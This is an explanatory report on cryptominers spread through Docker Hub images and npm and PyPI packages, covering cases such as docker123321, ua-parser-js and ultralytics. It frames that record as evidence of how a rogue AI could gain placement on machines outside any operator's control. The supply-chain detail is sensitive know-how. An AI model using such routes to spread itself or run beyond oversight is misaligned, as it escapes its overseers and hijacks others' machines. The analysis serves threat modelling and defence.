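# Cryptominers in container images and software packages, and what they show about rogue AI

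## How container images and packages reach a machine, and what a miner does there

A registry is a public service that stores software for users to download. Docker Hub holds container images, which are packaged file systems ready to run. npm and PyPI hold packages, which are smaller pieces of reusable code for JavaScript and Python, respectively. Since at least 2017, criminals have used all three registries to spread miners, programs that use computing power to earn cryptocurrency, and run them on other people's machines without their consent. Security researchers call this cryptojacking.

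Placement means getting code to run on a machine and keeping it there. The miners leave a long record of what it takes to achieve this through ordinary installation. A rogue AI, an AI system that runs and pursues goals outside the control of any developer or operator, would need placement too. How much we can learn about that possibility from the miners' record depends on how an image or a package gets from a stranger's account to running on someone's machine.

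### An image, from upload to running container

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs. *What is an image?*, an introductory guide from the container software company Docker, gives the example of a database image, which holds the database program, its configuration files and the libraries it depends on. Running an image creates a container.

Publishing an image takes a few minutes. The steps in Docker's *What is a registry?* are to sign up for a free account, confirm it by email, create a repository (a named folder for related images), set it to public, build an image and push it. No one at Docker looks at the image at any step. The free plan allows unlimited public repositories.

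An image consists of layers, each a set of files added, changed or removed relative to the layer below. A finished image cannot change, but anyone can add layers to it and publish the result as a new image. Most images are made this way. For example, a developer might start from the Python image and add an application. An attacker can likewise add a miner to an image that holds a working copy of well-known software, such as a database. Because the database works, the user may have no reason to look further.

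Users ask for an image by repository name and tag, which is a label such as "latest" or a version number. When a publisher pushes a second image under the same tag, the registry moves the tag from the old image to the new one, as Google Cloud's *Container concepts* explains. Someone who inspected "latest" in March may therefore run a different image in April. A user who wants the same image every time can ask for it by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's content. Tags also let one repository offer a separate version for each type of processor, and some publishers of miners have used them this way so that their miners run on more machines.

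The command that starts a container sets off a fixed sequence, which Docker lists in its overview of the software:

1. If the machine lacks the image, Docker pulls it from the registry. Unless the user has configured something else, that registry is Docker Hub.
2. Docker creates a container from the image and adds a writable layer on top, where the running program can store changes.
3. It connects the container to a network. By default the container can reach outside networks through the host machine's connection.
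4. It runs the start command.

The image's author writes that start command. Users can override it (Docker, 2024), but those who just want the software to work have little reason to, so the author usually decides what runs first. The container isolates its processes from the rest of the machine, which helps against a program that tries to read the owner's files. This isolation does much less against a miner, which needs processor time and an outgoing connection and gets both under the default settings.

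A pull is one request for an image, as the registry counts it. The machine requests the manifest, which lists the image's layers, and then downloads any layers it doesn't already have. Docker pointed out when it explained its download limits that the machine may already have every layer, so a pull may move almost no data. Under Docker's current rules, an ordinary image counts as one pull, and an image built for several processor types counts as one pull for each type. Docker Hub reports a single pull count per repository, combining all tags. You can't tell from this count how many machines made the requests or whether anyone started the image afterwards.

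Anyone may publish on Docker Hub, but Docker labels part of the catalogue as trusted. Docker's *Trusted content* lists four groups, each with its own badge: Official Images, a curated set that includes the common operating systems and programming languages; Hardened Images, which Docker maintains itself; images from Verified Publishers, which are commercial companies; and images from open-source projects that Docker sponsors. The Verified Publisher badge means that Docker's staff have checked the publisher's identity, not that they have assessed any particular image. Docker (2026) tells users to keep reviewing the images they pull, to request them by digest instead of by tag, and to check signatures.

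The labels cover a small part of a very large catalogue. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, crawled 12.7 million public repositories and scanned the 52,895 with the widest reach, counting pulls of their own images and of images built on them. Only 130 of those were Official Images. The study calls the rest community images, which would include those from Verified Publishers. Just 113 repositories accounted for 60.6% of all pulls, while the median repository had 62 pulls. A new image from an unknown publisher starts with few pulls, so the publisher needs some way to get it pulled.

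### A package, from name to running code

Packages arrive by a less visible route, because the user does not choose most of them. A developer's project lists the packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each, such as any release from 4.2 up to but not including 5.0. A package manager (npm for JavaScript, pip for Python) picks a version of each package that fits. It then does the same for the packages that those packages need, called dependencies, until it has the whole tree. Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) reviewed 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and the Ruby registry RubyGems in *Backstabber's Knife Collection*. They noted that a project can end up with dozens or hundreds of dependencies, each with its own maintainers, accounts and build machines that an attacker could target.

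A package with no malicious code of its own can still deliver some by naming a malicious package as a dependency, as one PyPI package in the collection did. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a genuine package, and the version number falls within the range a project accepts, the package manager may install it on the next update without anyone having chosen it. A lockfile, which records the exact versions a project used last time, prevents this until somebody updates the lockfile.

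Code in a package can run at several moments:

- **At install.** The package includes a script for the package manager to run during installation. Genuine packages use such scripts mostly to compile parts written in other languages.
- **At import.** The code runs when a program loads the package.
- **When a program calls a function.** The attacker has changed one of the package's functions, and nothing happens until the application uses it.

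In Ohm and colleagues' collection of malicious packages from 2015 to 2019, 56% acted at install, 43% at runtime (on import or when a function was called), and 1% when someone ran the package's tests. None of the RubyGems packages acted at install, because Ruby had no equivalent install step to abuse. About a third of all the packages were droppers, programs that download their payload from somewhere else, so a package can deliver a miner without containing one. These shares describe malicious packages in general, and financial gain, which includes mining, was the main purpose of only 3% of them.

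The install route has since narrowed on npm. For years, npm let every package in the dependency tree run any code at install, including packages the developer had never heard of, a default that *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) criticized. Two rival JavaScript package managers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked this by default. npm followed with version 12, released on July 8, 2026 (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). It runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has explicitly allowed them, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The change applies only to people who upgrade, and package code can still run when an application imports it or calls its functions, so a miner can start then without an install script.

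Like Docker Hub, npm and PyPI let anyone publish, but they have no curated core like the Official Images. Some releases carry provenance, signed evidence of which source code and build system produced them. Users mostly rely, though, on a package's name and its maintainer's reputation, and attackers exploit both. In Ohm and colleagues' collection, 61% of the packages had names that closely resembled existing ones, often differing by one letter or hyphen. The next most common method was to infect a genuine package, frequently by using stolen login details. Unless the user isolates it in a container, a package's code normally runs with the same rights as the person or build system that installed it.

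### What a miner does

In cryptocurrency mining, computers on a network compete by repeating one calculation with different inputs until one of them gets a result that meets a target. The winner adds the next batch of payments to the shared ledger and earns new coins. More computing power allows more tries, and the miner's operator can profit from them even when someone else pays for the electricity.

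Ordinary computers have no realistic chance of competing to mine many cryptocurrencies, because other miners use graphics cards or chips built only for mining. Monero is an exception. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 30 malicious mining images on Docker Hub, and Monero was the most common coin among them. Unit 42 gave three reasons for this. Monero's calculation favors general-purpose processors, which every server has, while most containers run without a graphics card. Its ledger hides payments, which makes the money hard to trace. And about US$100 million of Monero changed hands each day at the time, so thieves could sell it easily.

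Most of the Monero images ran XMRig, a free, open-source mining program. By default, such programs spend a small share of their mining time earning coins for their developers, but attackers can set that share to zero because the code is open. Many people run XMRig on their own hardware, so finding it in an image is weak evidence of malicious intent. Unit 42 counted an image as malicious only after matching its wallet to earlier attacks.

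A wallet address works like an account number that anyone can pay into, but only the holder of a secret key can spend from. A pool is a service that splits the guessing among many machines and divides the reward by how much work each did. A single hijacked server might take years to win a reward alone, but in a pool it earns small amounts from the first day. Once started, the miner connects to the pool, receives a piece of work, sends back results and requests more, until someone stops it. It doesn't need the owner's passwords or files. The owner may eventually notice a slow machine or, as Unit 42 observed of poorly monitored cloud accounts, an inflated bill.

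A miner has to identify the account the pool should pay, so the image or package normally contains a wallet address or pool login that an analyst can find. Some pools let anyone look up how much a given address has mined, which Monero's own ledger does not reveal. Unit 42 could look up earnings this way for half of its 30 images, and it extrapolated to the rest to estimate a total of about US$200,000. The addresses and logins also showed that several Docker Hub accounts belonged to one operation.

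Estimates of this kind are better evidence than most numbers in this field because they are based on work that machines actually did, but they can be too high or too low. The extrapolation assumes that the images whose pools published nothing earned about as much as the others, which nobody can check. An address found in an image also collects from any other machines that mine to it, including ones the attackers reached by a different route, which inflates the estimate. If an attacker uses several addresses and only one is found, the estimate will understate their earnings.

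### Deceiving users, or storing files for intruders

That different route is common enough to change how to read everything else. Attackers use registries in two distinct ways.

One way attackers use a registry is to deceive people who pull an image or install a package. The attacker publishes something that looks useful, or that looks like something else, and waits for people to download it. The registry is the attacker's way onto the victim's machine, which would never have run the miner without the upload.

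The other use of a registry is to store files for machines that the attackers have already entered. Docker's background program, which starts and stops containers, accepts commands through an interface that an operator can open to the network. If the operator leaves it open to everyone, an intruder can tell the server to run any image, and the server will fetch that image from Docker Hub just as it would for its owner. The intruder doesn't need to trick anyone into running the image, and uses the registry only as a free, reliable download site that the server already uses. Unit 42 says it had seen attackers deploy miners from Docker Hub in this way for several years, and that this prompted its search.

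Few of the 30 images in Unit 42's list have names that look like bait, which suggests that much of what it found was storage. Several repositories have "xmrig" in their names, which would be unlikely to attract someone looking for a web server. Another, "kblockd", shares its name with a routine part of the Linux system, which would be more useful for reassuring an administrator checking running programs than for attracting a user searching a catalogue. Names are weak evidence, though, and an image can be both storage and bait.

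A pull count rises by one whether a deceived user or an intruder's script fetches the image, so its meaning depends on which of these accounts for most of the pulls. Unit 42's 30 images had more than 20 million pulls in total. If most came from deceived users, a stranger with a free account can get code onto a huge number of machines just by uploading it. If most came from intruders' scripts, the figure mainly reflects how often already compromised servers fetched an image, perhaps the same servers many times, and the hard part of the attack was breaking into those servers.

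## Miners in Docker Hub images: takedowns and registry scans

Most of the evidence about the first widely reported miner campaign on Docker Hub points to intruders. *Cryptojacking invades cloud. How modern containerization trend is exploited by attackers* (2018), a report by the security company Kromtech, traces the history of an account called docker123321. The account offered 17 malicious images, many named after well-known server programs such as Tomcat and MySQL. Together, the images had more than 5 million pulls.

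### docker123321, 2017 to 2018

Kromtech listed the creation time of every image. With the dates of the complaint and the removal from news reports, the sequence is:

- About May 2017: someone opens the account.
- July 25 to August 22, 2017: the first three malicious images appear.
- September 1, 2017: a user complains about the account on GitHub.
- October 13 to December 12, 2017: four more images appear.
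- January 2, 2018: the security company Sysdig publishes a record of an attack that used one of the images.
- January 5 to February 7, 2018: the last ten images appear.
- Early May 2018: the security company Fortinet reports on the images and traces them to a single attacker.
- May 10, 2018: Docker removes all 17.

GBHackers' *Hackers Mined Monero Worth $90000 by Pushing 17 Malicious Images* gives the date of the first complaint to the registry, and the news site Threatpost gives the date of the removal. By these dates, the registry took 251 days to act. The account published 14 of its 17 images during that time.

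Kromtech's list shows that the images' exposure time, from upload until users could no longer install them, was at most 289 days for the oldest image and 92 days for the newest. Kromtech wrote that the images had been on Docker Hub for an entire year, but only the account was about that old.

A reader's comment under LWN's *Backdoored images downloaded 5 million times finally removed from Docker Hub* (2018) quotes what appears to be the first complaint about one of the images. A faulty firewall setting had left the Docker interface on the complaining user's server open to the internet, and someone had used it to run the image. The user concluded that the image's makers were searching the internet for servers exposed this way.

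Sysdig's record supports that conclusion. It came from a honeypot, a server that researchers leave open to see who attacks it. Stemm (2018), in *Fishing for Miners*, set up a machine running Kubernetes, which manages containers across many computers, and opened its control interface to everyone. Four days later someone used the interface to start a container from docker123321's "mysql" image. The container added a line to the host machine's task schedule to download and run a script every minute. The script, which had the file name of a picture, would have shut down rival miners and installed its own, but the line contained a formatting mistake, so the host never ran the script. The attacker kept trying every five minutes for about a week, or roughly 2,000 times. If each attempt sent a request to Docker Hub, this one server added about 2,000 pulls to the count without ever mining anything.

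The container could change the host's task schedule only because the attacker had started it with access to the folder that holds the schedule. Containers don't have access to the host's folders by default. Kromtech described how five of the 17 images work, and all five write to folders on the host. This method would normally fail with the inexperienced user Kromtech worried about, who pulls "tomcat" and starts it without sharing those folders. The images make more sense as tools for someone who already controls Docker on the machine. The researchers quoted in TechCrunch's *Tainted, crypto-mining containers pulled from Docker Hub* (2018) likewise assumed that the attackers had a script to find misconfigured Docker and Kubernetes installations.

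Nine of the images led to a miner. The other eight gave the attacker remote control of the host, either through a connection back to the attacker's server or through an added login key. This is more access than mining requires, because the attacker could return later and run any program. Deleting the image would not remove a scheduled task or login key from the host.

The best-known figure from the case, 544.74 Monero (about $89,000), covers only one wallet. Kromtech found the wallet's address in a script that one image downloaded, and the script started five containers from another account's mining image. The total could therefore understate or overstate what docker123321 earned. Threatpost wrote that the attackers earned the money in 30 days, but that period does not appear in Kromtech's report.

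### azurenql, 2019 to 2021

In June 2020, Chitwadgi and Rajewar of Unit 42 reported the next large case in *Attackers Cryptojacking Docker Images to Mine for Monero*. An account called azurenql, active since October 2019, had six mining images. Their summary gives a total of more than 2 million pulls, but the counts they list for the six images add up to about 3.37 million, including 1.48 million for one image. When a container started, a script counted the processor cores, changed a memory setting to speed up mining and launched XMRig. The script sent the miner's traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and where it goes.

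The account's name resembles Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and might attract a careless user. The image names consist mainly of numbers, which match parts of the addresses of the servers that the miners reported to. These names help an attacker keep track of several servers, but they mean nothing to someone looking for Azure software. They suggest that intruders' scripts made most of the pulls, but the evidence is indirect because Chitwadgi and Rajewar did not establish how the containers came to start on victims' machines.

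One wallet linked to the images had earned 525.38 Monero, then worth about $36,000, and was still active in the spring of 2020. The total is probably higher. The wallet collected its earnings through a public pool, but the commands listed for the six images sent their work to servers that the attackers ran themselves, and outsiders can't look up the earnings from those servers.

Docker removed the azurenql account about eight months after its first images appeared, soon after Unit 42 reported it, but the campaign continued. In its 2021 search for miners, Unit 42 linked four more Docker Hub accounts to the same campaign. They held 15 of the 30 images found and more than 10 million of the 20 million pulls, and some of their repositories had names built from the same server addresses. Unit 42 did not say when these accounts were opened. They may have replaced azurenql, or they may have run alongside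 it from the start, in which case Docker removed one of five accounts.

### What four registry scans found

Scans of a registry's contents can find miners that nobody has complained about, unlike case reports, which begin with an attack or a complaint. Four security companies have published such scans since 2020, but their results are hard to compare because each company searched a different set of images for different things.

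In the broadest scan, *Operation Red Kangaroo* (2020), Prevasio set out to test all of the roughly 4 million public images then on Docker Hub. It ran each image in an isolated environment, recorded its behavior and searched its files with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Its staff also checked hundreds of images by hand to remove false alarms. This left 6,432 images, or 0.16% of the total, that Prevasio called malicious or potentially harmful. Of these, 2,842 (44%) were miners, with 129.5 million pulls.

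The publishers of most of these images openly advertised that they contained a miner. Prevasio included them because an employer would not want staff to run one at work. Five images had about 70 million of the 129.5 million pulls, and one of the five, named "monero-miner", had 22 million. Such an image has legitimate users, but intruders can use it too, as the docker123321 script did with another account's mining image. Prevasio also found a substantial number of miners disguised as ordinary applications, but the 44% and the 129.5 million include the openly advertised miners as well.

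Prevasio ran the images because some download their harmful part only after they start, as docker123321's mining images did, and a scan of the stored files can miss it. Many harmless images also download files from elsewhere. Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Uncontained Danger*, collected 200,000 images and found that 13% of those they evaluated depended on something elsewhere on the internet. A download at startup is therefore weak grounds for suspicion. Even an image that users request by its digest can behave differently from one month to the next if what it downloads changes.

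Prevasio's test could also have missed some miners. It used 800 machines for one month, which leaves less than ten minutes per image if each machine handled one at a time. The test could have missed a miner that waited longer before downloading anything. Prevasio tested only one tag per repository, and it couldn't download 10% of the images because their tags were missing. Antivirus labels can also mislead. ClamAV labels flatmap-stream as a coin miner, but it is a malicious npm package that steals bitcoin. It was in 1,482 of the images because a popular package listed it as a dependency. Prevasio counted these images separately from the miners.

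Unit 42 applied a much stricter test in March 2021. Its scanner detected only simple mining programs, and an image was listed only if its wallet matched one from an earlier attack. The matching made false alarms unlikely, but it favored campaigns that also attacked exposed servers, because researchers learn about many wallets from those attacks. A campaign that only deceived users and paid into a new wallet would not have made the list. The number of accounts is also uncertain, since Unit 42 reports 10 but its list of images includes 12 accounts.

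Sysdig scanned Docker Hub in 2022, and Chierici (2023) presented the work in *Analysis on Docker Hub Malicious Images*. CNCF's *Researchers at Sysdig find over 1650 malicious containers in public Docker Hub*, an entry in an industry foundation's catalogue of attacks, reports 1,652 malicious images among more than 250,000 Linux images from unverified publishers. Miners were the largest group. Malicious images made up about 0.66% of the images scanned, four times Prevasio's share. Sysdig's exclusion of verified publishers can't explain much of the difference, because they account for few of the images on Docker Hub. Its definition of "malicious" probably matters more, since the count included many images with embedded secrets, such as passwords or login keys, and many with tools for getting around network filters. A login key in an image may be a back door, or the publisher may have left it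 there by accident.

A 2020 study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Kapelinski and colleagues, found 42 malicious images among 2.2 million, about 0.002%. Prevasio's share from the same year is about 85 times as high. Docker Hub is unlikely to have changed that much within a few months, so most of the difference must come from the detectors and from what each team counted as malicious.

The most recent scan is by Flare, a security company that keeps a searchable index of the files inside image layers. In *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub*, Morag (2025) searched this index for "xmrig" and grouped similar results. One group contained 64 images, uploaded between June 26 and September 15, 2021, with 6,498,377 pulls in total. No user had starred any of them. Their names copied about three dozen common programs, including MySQL, Nginx and WordPress, yet all 64 were almost the same size.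 The one that Morag describes contained a basic Linux system, with a miner in a folder named after the program that the image imitated. The miner started with the container. Searching for "xmrig" works well for images like these, but it misses images that use other mining programs or download their miner later.

Morag also found a newer group of ten images with 31,462 pulls and AI-related names such as "ai-train" and "predict". He estimated that their wallets had received 35 to 40 Monero over about four months, worth $5,200 to $6,300. That implies a price of about $150 per Monero. The price was near that level for much of 2023 and 2024, but it stayed well above $200 from August to December 2025. Morag says the images were uploaded from August to November but doesn't make the year clear. If the payments date from late 2025, his dollar estimate is too low. At $300 per Monero, the same coins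 would be worth $10,500 to $12,000. He also doesn't explain where he got the payment records, which Monero's ledger hides. Either sum is small, and Morag gives no earnings for the group of 64.

### Intruders' scripts and deceived users

There is direct evidence that intruders started the containers in several campaigns besides docker123321. SANS Internet Storm Center's *A Dive into malicious Docker Containers* describes attacks on open Docker interfaces in which the attacker started a mining image called "picture124" and set it to restart whenever it stopped. The image had more than 100,000 pulls. Unit 42's 2021 list of 30 images includes one with the same name under a different account.

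Unit 42 also described Graboid, a worm that spread between unsecured Docker servers using an image from Docker Hub. An infected server repeatedly picked three others at random from a list of vulnerable machines. It installed the worm on the first, stopped the miner on the second and started the miner on the third. So mining on an infected machine started and stopped at irregular times, on commands from other victims' machines. More recently, Morag found another image, outside his two groups, used in attacks on exposed Docker interfaces.

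Some accounts of these cases confuse the two uses of the registry. Threatpost described the 30 images from 2021 as trojanized software available to cloud developers, although Unit 42 had begun its search because of attacks by intruders. TechRadar reported 20 million pulls as infections in its headline, *Malicious Docker Hub containers infect 20 million with cryptomining malware*.

An image whose name imitates genuine software may still have been intended for intruders. Remillano's *Malicious Docker Hub Container Images Used for Cryptocurrency Mining* reported two images called "alpine" and "alpine2", after a small Linux system that many developers build on. Remillano discovered them because someone tried to start one on a honeypot, although the names look like bait. Such a name can help an intruder by reassuring an administrator, as "kblockd" might.

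This makes Flare's 64 images harder to interpret, though they otherwise look like the clearest attempt at deception. Morag suggests that scripts, templates and misconfigured build systems could pull them automatically because the image names look normal. But each image sits under an account name made of random-looking letters and digits, so a user would have to pick it over the official image of the same program. That user would get no working database or web server, and would have an immediate reason to delete the image. The 64 images average just over 100,000 pulls each, and human error alone seems unlikely to explain that many. Morag takes the high pull counts and the lack of stars as signs of "automated or deceptive consumption", a phrase that covers both explanations.

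The ten AI-themed images are more plausible as bait. Their account names look ordinary, their subject is fashionable, and their pull counts are low enough that a good part of the pulls could have been mistakes. aitbytes' *Demonstrating Risks*, a student project, analyzed another likely example, a miner hidden in an image named after Liferay, a program for building company websites. But there is no known victim who pulled any of these images by mistake.

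That gap is partly due to how researchers collect evidence. A honeypot records people who break into servers, but nobody has an equivalent for developers who choose the wrong image. A developer who notices the mistake will probably delete the image without telling anyone. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that few people fell for these images. Intruders' scripts certainly produced some of the pulls, but nobody has shown that deceived users produced a large share of them.

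### What Docker did with the reports

In 2017 a user who found a miner had no obvious way to tell Docker. Kromtech collected complaints about this from Twitter and GitHub. Docker offered a security scanning service, but it only checked an image's components against lists of known vulnerabilities, so it could miss a miner in an image with no vulnerable components. Docker ended the free version of the service in March 2018. After the removal of the 17 images, Docker's head of security, David Lawrence, told Threatpost that users should know who made an image, scan it before running it and prefer official images where possible. Users were still asking for a "Report" button on every account and repository in a later forum discussion, *Hi, this user is posting Malicious Images on DockerHub*.

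Security companies have since had images removed more quickly. Unit 42 ran a honeypot in March and April 2021 and recorded 850 attacks, more than three quarters of them cryptojacking. Unit 42 said Docker's security team quickly removed the images it reported. Docker also removed the two images that Remillano found. None of these accounts gives the number of days the removals took.

| Images | Online when the report appeared? | Docker's response |
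|---|---|---|
| docker123321 (17) | Yes for Fortinet's report; no for Kromtech's, a month after the removal | Removed all 17 on May 10, 2018 |
| azurenql (6) | No | Removed the account after private notice |
| Prevasio's scan (6,432) | Online during the scan, which ended shortly before | Not known |
| Unit 42's search (30) | Online during the search; later status not known | Not known |
| Sysdig's scan (1,652) | Online during the scan; later status not known | Not known |
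| Morag's two groups (74) | Apparently yes | Not known |

Morag's wording suggests that the 64 images from 2021 were still available in December 2025. If so, they had been on Docker Hub for more than four years, far longer than docker123321's images lasted. It would also mean that removal within days, when it happens, depends on someone noticing the image and telling Docker.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) shows how fast removal can be for an image that many people watch. Attackers published hijacked releases of Trivy, a popular security scanner, that could steal passwords and keys. The first appeared on March 19, 2026, and Docker and Trivy's developer removed the compromised versions about three and a half days later, on March 23. A miner uploaded from an unknown account has no such developer to report it. Large-scale abuse can also build up before an outsider reports it.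 The security company JFrog found millions of repositories that contained no image and served only to display malicious links, and Docker then deleted the ones JFrog had reported.

Removing an image does little to stop its publisher. According to CNCF's entry on the Sysdig scan, most attackers upload only a couple of malicious images, so banning one account hardly changes the total. Some attackers use compromised Docker Hub accounts, which Trend Micro linked to mining in 2021. A reader also commented under LWN's article in 2018 that anyone who controls Docker on a server can make it fetch images from another registry. TechRadar's *Docker APIs under attack once again* reported that the security company Aqua later saw attackers avoid registries altogether by building the image on the victim's machine. Takedowns therefore protect users who might choose the image by mistake more than they protect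 owners of exposed servers.

### The miners' share of Docker Hub

The 2026 crawl by Kapelinski and colleagues covered 12.7 million repositories, which had 663.8 billion pulls in total since the registry began. The images of docker123321 and azurenql, Unit 42's 30 and Flare's 74 had about 35 million pulls combined, or roughly 0.005% of that total (one pull in 19,000). The comparison is approximate because the crawl covers only repositories that still existed in 2026, and Docker had deleted some of the mining images years earlier.

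The large mining images have far more pulls than most repositories. About 95% of all repositories have fewer than 1,000 pulls, and only some 57,000, less than half a percent, have 100,000 or more. The average image in Flare's older group is in this set, and so are azurenql's four largest, each with more than 500,000 pulls. Docker could check a set of this size regularly, since Kapelinski and colleagues scanned almost as many images with six programs on 13 ordinary computers. Images with 100,000 pulls, no stars and no recognizable publisher would be a sensible place to start.

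This kind of screening would miss smaller campaigns. The ten AI-themed images averaged about 3,100 pulls, and some 630,000 repositories have at least 1,000 pulls. An image pulled by a few dozen people would be close to the median of 62 pulls, and millions of other repositories would have similar counts.

The crawl doesn't show how many miners are on Docker Hub now, because the six programs checked for vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and exposed passwords, not malware. Extrapolating from the older scans doesn't help much because the results differ so widely. If the share that Liu and colleagues found in 2020 held for all 12.7 million repositories, about 240 would be malicious. With Sysdig's share, the total would be about 84,000, and an unknown number of those would be miners.

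## Miners in npm and PyPI packages

Nobody has identified a victim who pulled a mining image from Docker Hub by mistake, but such victims are known on PyPI. In December 2024, people who had updated a popular library complained publicly that it was mining on their machines, which no intruder had broken into beforehand. Cases like this are better evidence than pull counts of what an attacker can achieve just by publishing something. Some attackers published new packages that imitated known ones, and others took over a genuine package and published a malicious release of it.

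### Lookalike packages

SymPy is a popular Python library for symbolic mathematics, such as solving equations exactly. On January 17, 2026, someone published a package called sympy-dev on PyPI and copied SymPy's description word for word to pass it off as a development version of the library. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 1,100 downloads within days.

The package was a modified copy of SymPy with malicious code in some of its polynomial functions. Participants in *Find out more information about a typosquatted package*, a discussion on Python's forum, traced the code to two of them. One solves cubic equations, and the other computes a Gröbner basis, a standard way of simplifying a system of polynomial equations. Installing or importing the package did nothing harmful. When a program called either function, the code downloaded a configuration and a miner from the attacker's server,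 then ran the miner from memory without saving it as a file.

This made the malicious code harder to find, but many of the 1,100 downloads can't have led to any mining, because many SymPy users never call those functions. The attacker may also have made a mistake. The code in the forum discussion replaces the running Python program with the miner instead of running both. If that excerpt is complete, the user's calculation would have stopped without an answer, which the user was likely to notice.

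Kirill Boychenko of the security company Socket, which analyzed the package, pointed out that the added code could fetch and run any program, not only a miner. The attacker could have switched programs by changing the file on the server, without publishing a new version of the package.

The package was still available when The Hacker News first reported on it, but was gone by January 24. StableBuild, a company that runs a mirror (a copy of the registry), dates the deletion to around January 23 on its *sympy-dev* page. The package was therefore available for six or seven days. StableBuild labels it as malicious but still offers the deleted files to its users.

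SymPy's developers did not discover sympy-dev themselves. One of them later found the news articles through a web search and asked on the forum whether PyPI had removed the package. A participant in the discussion presumed that AI agents now do this sort of work, but gave no evidence that one had written sympy-dev.

Other lookalikes had few downloads. In October 2021, one npm account published three packages called okhsa, klow and klown. Both klow and klown downloaded a miner during installation, and okhsa brought in one or the other as a dependency. Its own code did little except open Calculator on Windows, a common, harmless way to prove that code can run. The page for klown imitated that of ua-parser-js, a very popular legitimate package. But developers wouldn't type any of the three names by accident, and Sonatype's *Newly Found npm Malware Mines Cryptocurrency On Windows, Linux, MacOS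 Devices* (2021) says it isn't clear how the author meant to reach them. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious NPM Packages Caught Running Cryptominer On Windows, Linux, macOS Devices* (2021), okhsa had 112 downloads, klow 4 and klown 65.

Sonatype, which sells software that blocks malicious packages, gave the dates in a second report, *Popular npm Project Used by Millions Hijacked in Supply-Chain Attack* (2021). The first package, klow, appeared on October 12, and Sonatype's scanner flagged it in less than a day. A second, okhsa, appeared on October 13. npm took klow down, and within hours, on October 15, the same account published an identical package as klown. Sonatype reported the packages to npm that day, and all three were gone by the end of it. klow was therefore available for at most about three days, okhsa for at most about two, and klown for less than one. npm evidently removed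 klow without closing the account, so the author could upload it again under a new name.

OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists three more PyPI miners from 2026. OSV's *MAL-2026-35* (2026), from January 4, covers aiihttp, whose name is one letter away from aiohttp, a library for web requests. The malicious package downloaded and started a miner, then replaced itself with the genuine aiohttp, so a developer who checked afterwards would have found the package they meant to install.

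The second, from March 8, is xmrig-miner. OSV's *MAL-2026-1282* (2026) describes it as silently mining for a fixed wallet as soon as a program imports it. Since the package was openly named as a miner, it may have been bait for people who wanted to mine for themselves. OSV files it under a campaign named "pyutils-helper", so another package may also have brought it in as a dependency.

The third is pyqt6darktheme, named as if it provided a dark color scheme for desktop programs. OSV's *MAL-2026-6960* (2026) describes code that runs at install and downloads a program, which downloads further programs and starts mining. The record dates from July 8, 2026, the day npm released the version that blocks install scripts by default, but PyPI packages could still run code at install.

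OSV lists the date of each warning but not the date PyPI removed the package, so it is unknown how long these three packages were available.

### The ua-parser-js hijack

Websites use ua-parser-js, the package that klown had imitated, to identify a visitor's browser and operating system. It had nearly 8 million downloads a week, according to Rapid7's *NPM Library (ua-parser-js) Hijacked* (2021). On October 22, 2021, a week after npm removed klown, someone took over the npm account of the package's developer, Faisal Salman, and published three malicious versions (0.7.29, 0.8.0 and 1.0.0) that installed the same miner klown had.

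CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of NPM package ua-parser-js* suggests that the attacker used three version numbers to reach as many projects as possible. A project that accepted any 0.7 release would install 0.7.29 at its next update, and a project with no upper version limit would install 1.0.0.

The malicious code ran when the package was installed. *Node poisoning*, Gallagher's report for the security company Sophos, describes what it did on each operating system. On Linux, a script looked up the machine's country and stopped if it was Russia, Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. Otherwise it downloaded and started the miner XMRig. On Windows, the script didn't check the country, and it installed a password stealer as well as the miner. On macOS, the code did nothing. The password stealer targeted more than 100 Windows programs, including browsers and file transfer tools, according to a BleepingComputer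 analysis cited by Sonatype.

Salman noticed the attack when spam from hundreds of websites suddenly flooded his inbox, as ITPro's *Malware discovered in JavaScript Library accessed by millions each week* reported. The attacker most likely arranged the spam to bury npm's messages about his account. Meanwhile, several users wrote on the project's GitHub page that their security software had detected malware. Salman reported the three malicious versions to npm and published clean ones with higher version numbers, so that projects would replace the malicious ones at their next update. Gallagher adds that Salman could not unpublish the malicious versions himself.

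The malicious versions of ua-parser-js were available for about four hours, from 12:15 GMT until some time between 16:16 and 16:26. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, warned its users that they were probably affected if they had run Karma tests for the first time during almost the same period. Karma is a testing tool that some JetBrains projects use, and it depends on ua-parser-js, which many of those users would never have heard of.

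Sonatype found that the miner files in the malicious ua-parser-js versions were identical to those in klow and klown, and that the install scripts were very similar, although the wallet was different. This suggests that one attacker was behind both, but someone else could have copied the earlier packages. Either way, the same miner was distributed by two routes ten days apart. The three lookalikes had 181 downloads over about three days. At its usual rate, ua-parser-js would have had about 190,000 in four hours, though not all of those would have been of the malicious versions. Sophos found relatively few exposed systems among those it could see.

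The attacker may have bought access to the account. Rapid7 found an October 5, 2021 post on a Russian hacking forum offering access to an npm developer's account for $20,000. The seller did not name the package but claimed that it had more than 7 million installs a week and more than 1,000 dependent packages, and that the account had no two-factor authentication. The description fits ua-parser-js, but Rapid7 did not find proof of a connection.

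### The ultralytics hijack

In the next case, the attacker got in through the machines that built the package. The Python library ultralytics, which recognizes objects in images, had about 61 million downloads by December 2024. The project used GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and test jobs automatically. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), one of these jobs had access to the project's secret keys while handling changes proposed by outsiders. The job also inserted the name of each proposed branch into a command without checking the name. On December 4, an account called openimbot proposed two changes whose branch names contained commands, and the job ran those commands. The project had fixed a flaw of this kind in August 2024, then reintroduced it ten days later.

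PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how this led to a malicious release. The attacker tampered with the build cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download them again. The next release job used the altered files, which put the miner into the finished package even though the project's public source code stayed clean.

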